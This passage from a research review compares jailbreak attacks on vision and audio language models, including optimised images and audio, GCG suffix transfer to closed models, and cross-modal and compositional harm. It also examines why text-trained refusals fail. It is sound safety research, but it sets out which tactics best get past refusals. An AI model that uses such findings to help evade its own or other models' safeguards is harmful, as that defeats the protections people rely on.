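With the imitation tokeniser in place, images did better than text and needed about a third of the computation. But an ordinary user's image goes through the real tokeniser, where the text attack did better than both kinds of image. The 72.5% success rate in the paper's summary comes from a universal image made by skipping tokens, which works only on a modified copy of the model. With that much access, Rando and colleagues got 81.3% without an optimised image, by removing the model's internal "refusal direction" as it ran.

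As with text, "Sure" alone was a poor target. When Rando and colleagues optimised images for a target that contained only "Sure" and nothing about the request, the success rate fell from about 70% to below 20%.

### Does sound show the same pattern?

Digital sound is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples per second, so a ten-second recording has 160,000 numbers, about as many as the image in the earlier calculation. Each sample can usually take any of 65,536 values, so the scale is even finer than for pixels.

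Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest white-box results in *JALMBench*, a benchmark of 246 harmful requests. They tested AdvWave, an attack with two versions. The white-box version uses gradients to optimise the audio. In the black-box version, another model keeps rewording the request before software reads it aloud. An AI judge scored the replies.

| Model | Plain spoken request | White-box: optimised audio | Black-box: reworded request |
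|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 82.9% | 96.7% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 72.4% | 83.3% |

Optimised audio clearly works, especially on Qwen2-Audio, which refused most plain requests. LLaMA-Omni complied with more than half of them, so the 88.2% success rate against it is less impressive. SpeechGPT, which turns sound into discrete tokens, had the lowest white-box success rate. This is what one would expect if continuous input helps the attacker, but three models are too few to establish it.

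Rewording the request worked better than optimising the audio on all three models. Peng and colleagues' best-known figure, an average success rate of 96.2% over 12 models, comes from the version of the attack that rewords the request. It is therefore mainly evidence that models are vulnerable to rewording, although Peng and colleagues present it as a sign of weakness against direct manipulation of the audio signal.

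*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) compares attacks on Qwen2-Audio over 520 requests. Plain speech succeeded 2.7% of the time, GCG suffixes read aloud 7.7%, and white-box AdvWave 89.1%. The gap between the last two probably overstates the benefit of optimising sound directly, because a GCG suffix is often a string of nonsense, and reading it aloud probably destroys the exact tokens it depends on. Prompts from AutoDAN, a text attack that produces readable prompts, succeeded 64.8% of the time when read aloud.

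In the more recent *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered the sound without using a gradient and tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests. Plain speech succeeded 7.1% of the time. When they made 20 versions of each recording with random sound effects and counted a success if any version worked, the rate was 22.3%. Varying the way the speaker talked, such as the accent or emotion, raised it to 45.8%. The random effects explored the same huge space of recordings as a white-box attack, but without a gradient to guide them, and succeeded far less often than AdvWave. The two evaluations used different models and judges, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Feng and colleagues did not run any white-box attacks, and the three models in Peng and colleagues' white-box test date from 2023 and 2024.

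## Do optimised prompts work on models whose weights are secret?

An attacker can often remove an open model's refusals by training it further. White-box optimisation therefore gives the attacker something new only if the optimised prompts also work on closed models, whose weights are secret and which include the leading commercial models. In that case, the attacker could run the whole search on an open model and send the closed model only the finished prompt. If optimised prompts don't transfer, white-box attacks are mainly useful for testing models and defences.

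### The 2023 results for text

Zou and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on open chatbots, mainly Vicuna, and sent them to five commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The introduction to their paper gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. People still quote these figures, but the detailed results are more mixed.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
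|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The high figures come from the last row, where an attack counts as successful if any of four suffixes works. GPT-4's rate there is 46.9%, so "up to 84%" applies only to GPT-3.5. Another passage in the same paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. PaLM-2 had more chances to fail because Zou and colleagues drew eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. With four suffixes, that makes up to 32 chances per request.

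A single suffix still worked much better than the bare request on most of these models. The attack had transferred, since nobody had optimised anything against them. But GPT-3.5 was easy to jailbreak. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack had failed, and nearly all of them then worked.

Longer searches didn't always make a suffix work better on other models. In one run, the suffix's success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models stayed low. The later steps seem to have fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the source models.

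### The 2024 challenge

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the experiment on 13 open models. The researchers used the same three groups of source models as Zou and colleagues, made three suffixes for each group, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the bare request. The suffixes sometimes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

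Those three models had been trained on comparisons between replies, a method called preference optimisation. The models that were jailbroken had learned to refuse only by imitating example conversations. Suffixes optimised on preference-trained models transferred no better, and those made for Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model.

Meade and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, where they reproduced the transfer, and GPT-4, where they saw little. They say their results contradict the conclusion that such suffixes transfer reliably, but not the 2023 data. They give little weight to their tests of commercial models because the companies may have patched the models. Zou and colleagues had shown the companies their results before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

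### What could explain the difference?

The results differ partly because of how the studies counted successes. Zou and colleagues reported the success rate of the better of two suffixes, or the combined success of several, which is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can do. Meade and colleagues averaged over every suffix they made, which measures how dependable the method is. They also used a different judge and a more varied set of requests.

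The source attacks were weaker too. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes optimised directly on the model raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama-2 models together, two drew no harmful replies from either model. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and many had not converged. Testing a suffix that fails on its own source model reveals little about transfer. *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of defences, reports a similar problem with a newer model. GCG succeeded on 77% of requests on Mistral but 5% on Llama-3-8B, a difference the study attributes to Meta's safety training.

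This objection doesn't apply to the suffixes optimised on Vicuna, which is easy to attack. They failed on Llama-2 and Gemma, which is good evidence that transfer has limits.

Zou and colleagues suggested another explanation. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and its copy. That would explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target and why its result held up in replication, but not why the attacks also worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1. Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of GPT-4 and Claude and testing whether suffixes optimised on the copies worked better on the originals.

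The type of safety training probably matters as well. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to imitate replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with none for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but GCG broke it within the first few steps. Both models started from the same weights, so size and architecture can't explain why the copy was less resistant to GCG. Preference optimisation isn't sufficient protection, though, because GPT-3.5 had also been trained with it and was still vulnerable.

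Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. Both are small open models, and Llama 3.2 is the harder one to jailbreak. A well-defended model can therefore be useful for making suffixes that work on other models.

Jailbreaks also transfer better between similar models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open models, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared all 380 ordered pairs. Transfer was never weak between models that represented text in very similar ways. Some dissimilar pairs were also vulnerable to the same strong jailbreaks, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

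None of this shows that a suffix optimised on a small open model would work on a recent flagship model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that planted instructions optimised with GCG on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attack that queried GPT-5 directly and used another model to revise the wording after each reply succeeded about 5% of the time. Prompt injection is a different task from jailbreaking, but in these tests access to the target's replies helped more than gradients from a different model.

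### Images that work on one model

For images, the main evidence is Schaeffer and colleagues' study of more than 40 open vision-language models. They attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Each image worked on the model it was made to attack but had almost no effect on any other.

The researchers tested pairs of models that shared an encoder or a language model, and they included language models with and without safety training. They also varied the starting image and the harmful text used to guide the search. None of these changes produced transfer from one model to another. On this evidence, an attacker who correctly guessed which encoder a product used would gain little from it.

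Optimising one image against several models at once is a standard way to make attacks transfer between image classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three different groups of eight models, but each image failed on every model outside its group.

Rando and colleagues independently reached the same result with models that turn images into tokens. Images optimised on Chameleon-7B never worked on Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family. They raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 8.8% to 10.0%, one more success in 80 requests. Their best GCG suffix, also optimised on Chameleon-7B, raised the LLaVA-1.6 rate to 41.3%.

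### Close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easier, between four models that started with identical encoders, language models and connectors. The models differed only in that three were trained on extra data. An image optimised on the model without the extra data scored about 87.5% on it for harmful and helpful replies. The same image raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

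Further training weakened the attack. The researchers optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tested the image on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. A provider that regularly retrains its model may therefore disable some of these images unintentionally.

One small change in training prevented transfer completely. Developers can train a model in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together, or in one stage, with both trained together from the start. An image made for a one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage version, even though both had started from the same weights.

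Schaeffer and colleagues found strong transfer only when they optimised an image on eight of nine near-identical models and tested it on the ninth. The score came close to its maximum except when the ninth was the two-stage model, which still resisted. An outsider would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model, though a company that releases many open variants of its product might supply them.

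Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out transferable images. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches, which they thought might have changed the result.

### An earlier sign of transfer

Qi and colleagues reported partial transfer among three models in 2023, using the automated toxicity test described earlier. For each pair of models, they reported the result for the strongest of several images.

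| Image optimised on | Toxic replies from MiniGPT-4 | from InstructBLIP | from LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

All six transfers raised the toxicity. The largest increase was 23.3 percentage points, from using an image made for MiniGPT-4 on InstructBLIP. This was nearly as much as the 27.1 points from an image made for InstructBLIP itself. Both models contain the same language model, Vicuna, with its weights unchanged. Transfer to LLaVA, which uses Llama-2-Chat, was much weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly tested models whose language models had been trained further, which may be why sharing a language model helped transfer in 2023 but not in 2024.

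The two studies also measured different things. A model can become ruder when continuing a nasty sentence and still not give useful help with a crime. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about the 2023 result, which they describe as an increase in toxicity rather than a full jailbreak.

### Why might text transfer better than images?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that optimised images are hard to reuse on other models because there are vastly more possible images than suffixes. A huge number of images may exploit the quirks of one model, or of eight, and nothing steers the search towards one that exploits something all models share. Having so many possible images would also make optimisation easy, which would explain why eight models took no longer to jailbreak than one.

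*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains transfer differently, by distinguishing between changing a model's input and changing its internal representation of that input. Two models may represent the same input differently. On this account, an attack that changes the input can therefore work on both, while one that changes the internal representation works only on the model it was designed for.

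They prove a simple version of this. Suppose that a model turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a fixed list of weights. A second model computes exactly the same outputs, but with its internal vectors rotated. Any change to x then has the same effect on both. Adding a vector δ to the internal representation changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. In two dimensions, with w and δ both equal to (1, 0), the first output rises by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, the second doesn't change at all, and if Q is a half turn it falls by 1.

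With a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second model is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. For the strongest attack on the first model, its average size, as a share of the original effect, is about

√(2 / πH)

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters, this is roughly 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that vision-language models share text as an input, while an image acts more like a change to the internal representation because each model's connector translates it differently. To test this, they optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of models from Prismatic, the collection that supplied most of the models in the 2024 study, and tried each suffix on 14 other models. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the source models, and sharing an encoder made little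 or no difference.

They also traced the obstacle to the connector. Just after the connector, no two models they compared had similar representations of the same image, although models that shared a language model had similar representations again by its final layer. When the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model, the attacks transferred. Ordinary users can't upload such vectors, so this is evidence about the cause and not a practical attack. The connector explanation also fits the failure on the two-stage model, whose connector was trained separately.

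The proof does not fully support the argument. Pixels are also an input, and researchers have long known that images altered to fool one classifier can fool others. The theorem assumes two models that compute exactly the same outputs, but the outputs of real vision-language models differ, especially on strange images. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical model is much simpler than real networks. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, though they cover only models with a separate connector.

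### Later claims of image transfer

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that images optimised on open models also work on closed ones. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of up to 55.1% on Gemini. On the same set of requests, the simple attack it uses for comparison succeeded 33.8% of the time on the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, which means many of those requests don't need a strong attack.

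*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined disguised text with optimised images and succeeded 52.8% of the time on commercial models. These included GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, which were much stronger than most models tested in the transfer literature. The rate is for text and images together, so it can't show how much the images contributed.

Yang and colleagues also report that images optimised for one encoder transferred broadly to other models. This seems to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a shared encoder made no difference to transfer. But changing how a model interprets an image may be easier than getting it to stop refusing requests. The images that misled Bard and three other assistants in 2023 also came from attacks on encoders, and they only had to produce wrong descriptions.

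In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. They then tested reworded requests on other models with and without the image. These are the results for four of the open models on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues introduced.

| Target model | No attack | Reworded request alone | Reworded request and image |
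|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounted for nearly all of the effect. On the other three models the image clearly mattered, including on GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer than the source model. This is good evidence that an optimised image can transfer between small open models. Cui and colleagues also tested an image made with the 2023 method of Qi and colleagues. Its average success rate on models it was not optimised for was 5.6%, compared with 6.0% with no attack. The newer result therefore comes from a better search, and the earlier findings of failed transfer still hold for images made with older methods.

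The answers were less useful than these rates suggest. Cui and colleagues also scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V.

The effect on closed models was smaller. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, which are among their developers' small, cheap models. The average success rate rose from 20.0% without an attack to 32.3% with one. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 50 requests, so the increase is roughly five to seven more successes per model. Partly to avoid being blocked, the researchers left out the most harmful requests, which a provider would most want to refuse. They compared the attack with text alone only on open models, so some of the increase on closed models may come from the wording.

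Even where optimisation transfers, it may not be worth the effort. On another benchmark, the optimised image succeeded on 71.1% of requests, averaged over five open models. Pictures of written text, which can be made without the model's gradients or weights, succeeded on 66.5%. However, each request needs a new text picture, whereas the same optimised image is used for every request.

Transfer also depended on model size. When Cui and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the image generally worked less well on the larger ones. Images made on a 7-billion-parameter source model transferred better than those made on a 2-billion-parameter one. Cui and colleagues expect images made on still larger source models to work on larger targets, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

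## Why do refusals learned from text fail when a request takes another form?

A model that refuses a prohibited request typed in English may answer the same request when it is written in an image, spoken aloud, translated into Slovenian or placed inside a story. An attacker can make any of these changes without access to the model's weights.

Researchers offer four main explanations. Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two of them in 2023 for text-only chatbots. Safety training may cover fewer forms of input than the rest of the training does, or the user may exploit a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. The other two explanations come mostly from work on images. An image may disturb the internal activity that leads to a refusal, or a request may be harmless in each part and harmful only as a whole.

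All four explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results. The best tests put the same request in several forms and change as little else as possible.

### Gaps in safety training

Suppose the homework tutor was trained to withhold answers using only examples typed in English. It can also read photographs, because its general training included millions of them, so a pupil who photographs question 4 may get the answer.

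Real models may be in a similar position. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) say in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language model and get little safety training on images or video, because unsafe examples of those kinds are harder to collect. If this is why refusals fail, they should be weaker in forms that safety training covered less, and weaker still when a request combines two unusual features. The model must also be able to understand the request in that form to help with it.

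In one of the cleaner tests, Derner and Batistič (2025, *Beyond Words*) translated three random sets of 140 harmful prompts into seven languages. They sent them to three models as text and as a plain picture of the text, each with and without a well-known jailbreak prompt. GPT-4o judged the replies. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the seven languages.

| Model | Text | Text and jailbreak prompt | Picture of text | Picture and jailbreak prompt |
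|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 3% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

The averages combine languages with very different results. In English, turning the text into a picture hardly helped the attacker. The success rate rose from 1% to 5% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 2% to 3% on Qwen2-VL, and fell from 11% to 4% on Llama 4 Scout. In Slovenian it rose on all three models, from 2% to 21%, 9% to 29% and 5% to 22% respectively. Slovenian and pictures of text are each less common in training than typed English, and the attack succeeded far more often with both than with either alone.

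The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4.1-mini did badly on pictures of text in German (19%), a common language, and Llama 4 Scout did fairly well on pictures of text in Valencian (6%). The researchers translated the prompts with software and checked only some of the translations, so awkward wording may explain part of the differences between languages. It can't explain the difference between text and pictures within a language, because the words were the same.

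*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 1,900 prompts, changing the appearance or sound of the requests in simple ways, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies. According to the paper's summary, the attack success rate for some models rose from 0% on plain text to more than 75% on altered inputs.

The highest success rates come mainly from questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. On these questions, altered images succeeded up to 89% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 models, and altered speech succeeded 75% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% on the audio version of GPT-4o. For general harmful content, the best image attack reached 40.8% on Llama 4, and most of the altered speech succeeded less than 10% of the time. Image attacks on GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V peaked at 17% to 24% across all categories.

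This unevenness is some evidence for gaps in training. If pictures and sound weakened refusals in general, they should do so for most topics and most developers' models. Reading the questions aloud without altering the sound also had a much smaller effect. Success rates in the worst category were 25% on GPT-4o and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were close to zero in most others. So training seems to cover ordinary speech better than distorted speech.

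Kumar and colleagues' study is a weaker controlled comparison than Derner and Batistič's because its image attacks changed the wording of the requests as well as their form. The judge decided only whether a reply was inappropriate, not whether a technical answer was correct or useful. Kumar and colleagues also work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled comparison. The study combined each of 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions, one of which had no image, and three kinds of question, which made about 11,300 inputs for each of ten open models. In one part of the experiment, the only harmful content was in the image, and the text was a fixed, neutral question about how to do what the image showed. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives the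 refusal rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Typed request, no picture | Picture of the written request, neutral question | Picture of a harmful scene, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
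| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

Every model refused pictures of words more often than pictures of scenes, and the best ones refused pictures of words about as often as typed text. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read in the image. One would expect this if the models learned refusal from text.

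Two things probably make the gap look a little larger than it is. A picture of a scene with a neutral question is vaguer than a typed request, so answering it isn't always wrong. Li and colleagues also chose requests that models reliably refused as text, which makes any other form look worse.

The prediction about reading ability is harder to test. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to separate refusals from replies that merely failed to follow the instruction. On pictures of harmful text, Llama 3.2 Vision complied without any refusal only 4% of the time, but 84% of its replies failed to do the task. Often it mistook the picture for a request to identify somebody. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5, which both read text in images well, complied 60% and 22% of the time respectively. Ren and colleagues conclude that good text recognition makes a model more resistant,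 but their result for Qwen is evidence against this. Reading seems to make both compliance and a proper refusal possible, and the model's safety training then matters more.

Refusals can fail when the task changes as well as when the input does. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers requests to locate something in an image, rather than questions about it. Inside two models, harmful requests to locate things were represented more like harmless requests than the matching questions were. On a scale from harmless towards refusal, these harmful requests averaged 0.08 in one model. Safety training on this task raised that average to 0.49, while harmless requests moved only from 0.04 to 0.11.

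Still, gaps in safety training can't be the only cause, because form also affects behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, either as text or as a picture of the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 answered according to the passage more often when it was a picture, while the LLaVA models did so more often when it was text. Rendering harmful requests as pictures raised attack success by 7 percentage points on average. Some of that increase may come from a general inconsistency in how models handle text and images, which safety training didn't create.

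The explanation is also hard to use for prediction. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so outsiders usually can't tell in advance which forms it covered. When a model fails on pictures of German text, they can easily say afterwards that the data must have had a gap. The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from experiments in which researchers add the missing examples and refusals return, as they did for LLaVA in the work described next.

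### What an image does inside the model

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the presence of an image alone weakens refusals. They paired 1,110 harmful questions that a model could answer without an image with different pictures, keeping everything else the same. They used Llama-3.1-8B to judge the replies.

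LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 61.5% of the questions with their original pictures and 56.9% with a blank picture. When a written caption replaced the picture, the rate was 5.5%, and with the question alone it was 1.9%. A blank picture contains no request or hidden message, so the content of the image can't explain why the rate was so much higher with a blank picture than with the question alone.

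The model still refused nearly all the text-only questions after it was trained to work with images. That training may erase some of a language model's safety training, but such forgetting, another common suggestion, can't explain the failure either.

Liu and colleagues then looked at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They recorded the state at the last token of the input, by which point the model has taken in the whole request and is about to reply. In a two-dimensional plot of these states, inputs with any picture formed one group and text-only inputs formed another.

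The plot alone proves little, since a model has to represent whether there is a picture in order to talk about it. The stronger evidence comes from reversing the shift. In simplified form, the correction is

h* = h(question, picture) + α [h(question) − h(question, blank picture)]

where h is the hidden state, h* is the corrected state and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose, in a model with only two numbers in its hidden state, that the question alone gives (5, 1), the question with a blank picture gives (2, 3) and the question with a photograph gives (3, 6). If the first number represents the tendency to refuse, the photograph has cut it from 5 to 3. With α equal to 1, the corrected state is (3, 6) + (5, 1) − (2, 3) = (6, 4). This is the state for the question alone plus whatever the photograph adds beyond a blank picture.

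The correction required no training and reduced unsafe replies from 61.5% to 3.2%, though scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by about two points each. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it reduced unsafe replies from 31.8% to 0.8%. For comparison, safety training on examples with images reduced the smaller model's unsafe replies to 2.0% or less.

So the shift helps to cause the failures, at least in these models. But the correction may do more than undo the shift, because it seems to have made LLaVA-1.5-7B more cautious than it was without a picture. On a second set of 330 requests, the model's unsafe replies fell from 21.5% to 4.6% with the correction, compared with 12.7% for the same requests as text.

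The effect of a blank picture has largely disappeared since LLaVA-1.5 was released in 2023. In the ten models Li and colleagues tested, adding a blank picture to a typed harmful request lowered the refusal rate by at most 7 percentage points, and raised it by 10 in Qwen3-VL-2B. The likely reason, according to Ren and colleagues, is that early models inherited their safety from the language model, while the developers of several newer ones do some safety training after joining the language model to the encoder.

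A subtler form of the shift remains in newer models. To study it, D'Incà and colleagues computed the refusal direction from text alone. This direction is the measure Ball and colleagues used for suffixes. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same direction to measure how far an image moves a request towards or away from refusal.

In Gemma 3, D'Incà and colleagues found that the activity for both safe and unsafe images lay strongly towards refusal, although the model rarely refused either. If images simply pushed requests away from refusal, unsafe images should have been on the accepting side. The presence of any image contributed so much to the activity that it hid the small difference between safe and unsafe images. The researchers estimated this contribution by averaging the activity for plain coloured pictures, then subtracted it. Unsafe images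 then moved towards the refusals and safe ones towards the acceptances.

They then strengthened whatever refusal signal was left, and asked five models to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images.

| Model | Refused unsafe images, before | Refused unsafe images, after | Refused safe images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
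| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

The subtraction was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. Describing an unpleasant picture is often acceptable, and the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the low rates in the first column aren't failure rates. The experiment does show that these models can distinguish safe images from unsafe ones in terms they learned from text, and that this information usually has too little influence on the reply. In one case, the intervention also hurt general performance, cutting Qwen3.5's score on a general test from 50.8% to 38.2%.

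Li and colleagues came to a similar view by looking for the individual neurons responsible for refusals. In each model, they found between 48 and 130 neurons that mattered for refusing text requests, at most about 0.01% of the total. When they replaced the activity of these neurons with its average on safe requests, refusals of typed harmful requests fell by 43 percentage points on average. Refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral question fell by 20 points, so the neurons found with text also contribute to refusing harmful images.

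The same search with harmful images found between zero and nine neurons per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect on new images. Li and colleagues infer that whatever recognises harm in images is spread thinly through the model. Two other studies emphasise overlap between input types. *SafeNexus* (2026) reports safety neurons shared between types of input, and masking these neurons weakened the model's defences against attacks through every input type. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found a moderate overlap between languages and between text and images.

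These apparently conflicting results would be consistent if a model had one main mechanism for refusing, learned from text, that images activate only weakly. Silencing it would weaken refusals of every kind, as *SafeNexus* found, and a search for a separate visual mechanism would find little, as Li and colleagues found. However, in some of Li and colleagues' models, silencing the neurons mostly removed the standard wording of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse.

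### Harm that appears only in combination

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, give the example of a user who attaches a photograph of an open fire, says their hands are freezing and asks for the warmest place to put them. The question and the photograph are each harmless, but a helpful answer that takes both into account would tell the user to put their hands in the flames.

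An attacker can divide a prohibited request between the text and the picture, so that a filter that checks each part separately finds nothing prohibited in either. If the difficulty lies in interpreting the two together, models that reliably refuse harmful text should still fail on these requests, and getting better at recognising dangerous objects should not be enough to fix the problem.

In a pilot test reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B replied safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% of the time when the text was harmless and the picture supplied the harm. The researchers then read 200 of the model's failures. In 37%, the model seemed not to have detected the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element without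 raising any concern. In one case, it correctly identified an unnamed mechanical item as a firearm, then gave advice on swapping its parts.

So the model more often failed to act on the danger than to detect it. Measurements inside the model by Xiao, Cui and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared pairs of requests with the same picture and intention, one worded explicitly and the other innocently. The model's internal representations of the two versions were close together in subject matter but far apart along the refusal direction.

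The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in the layers that most affect refusal. Harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to the text, and harmful parts of the picture received 3.0% of its attention to the picture. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a picture takes up many more positions than a sentence, so attention to it is more spread out.

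Adding the activity produced by explicitly harmful text made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests it had failed to refuse. It also made refusal of harmless requests more likely, but much less so when the activity was added just before the refusal layers. These results measure how likely a reply was to begin as a refusal, so they don't by themselves show that complete replies became safe.

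Lee, Shu and Xiong found a similar separation between noticing harm and refusing in models already trained against combined harm. Signals inside these models distinguished harmful combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet removing the signals either left the refusals in place or made the output incoherent. So the internal activity that best shows a model has recognised a danger isn't necessarily what makes it refuse.

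A relatively small amount of training can correct much of this behaviour. On SIUO, a benchmark of image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave safe replies 26.3% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 13.2%. Lee, Shu and Xiong trained each model on 1,400 examples made from 700 ordinary photographs, and the rates rose to 69.5% and 73.7%. Such a large improvement from so few examples suggests that part of the problem is another gap in safety training. But around 30% of the replies were still unsafe, and their main argument is that a good score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a model would stay safe if its internal activity were interfered with.

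In a conversation, a user can also ask a series of mild questions whose answers together amount to something the model would have refused to provide all at once. Derner and Batistič tested only single messages, as did most of the other comparisons here, so these tests can't show how much harm a conversation adds.

In a video, the relevant material can be spread over many frames. Jain and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which spreading it this way got past defences that had worked on single images, but only 4 of the 65 attack studies in their survey are specifically about video. D'Incà and colleagues tested four models on 2,264 unsafe videos paired with harmless-sounding questions. The models refused between 4.7% and 28.8% of them. Strengthening the refusal direction taken from text raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.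 The test didn't include still frames from the same videos, so it can't show whether motion weakens refusals.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

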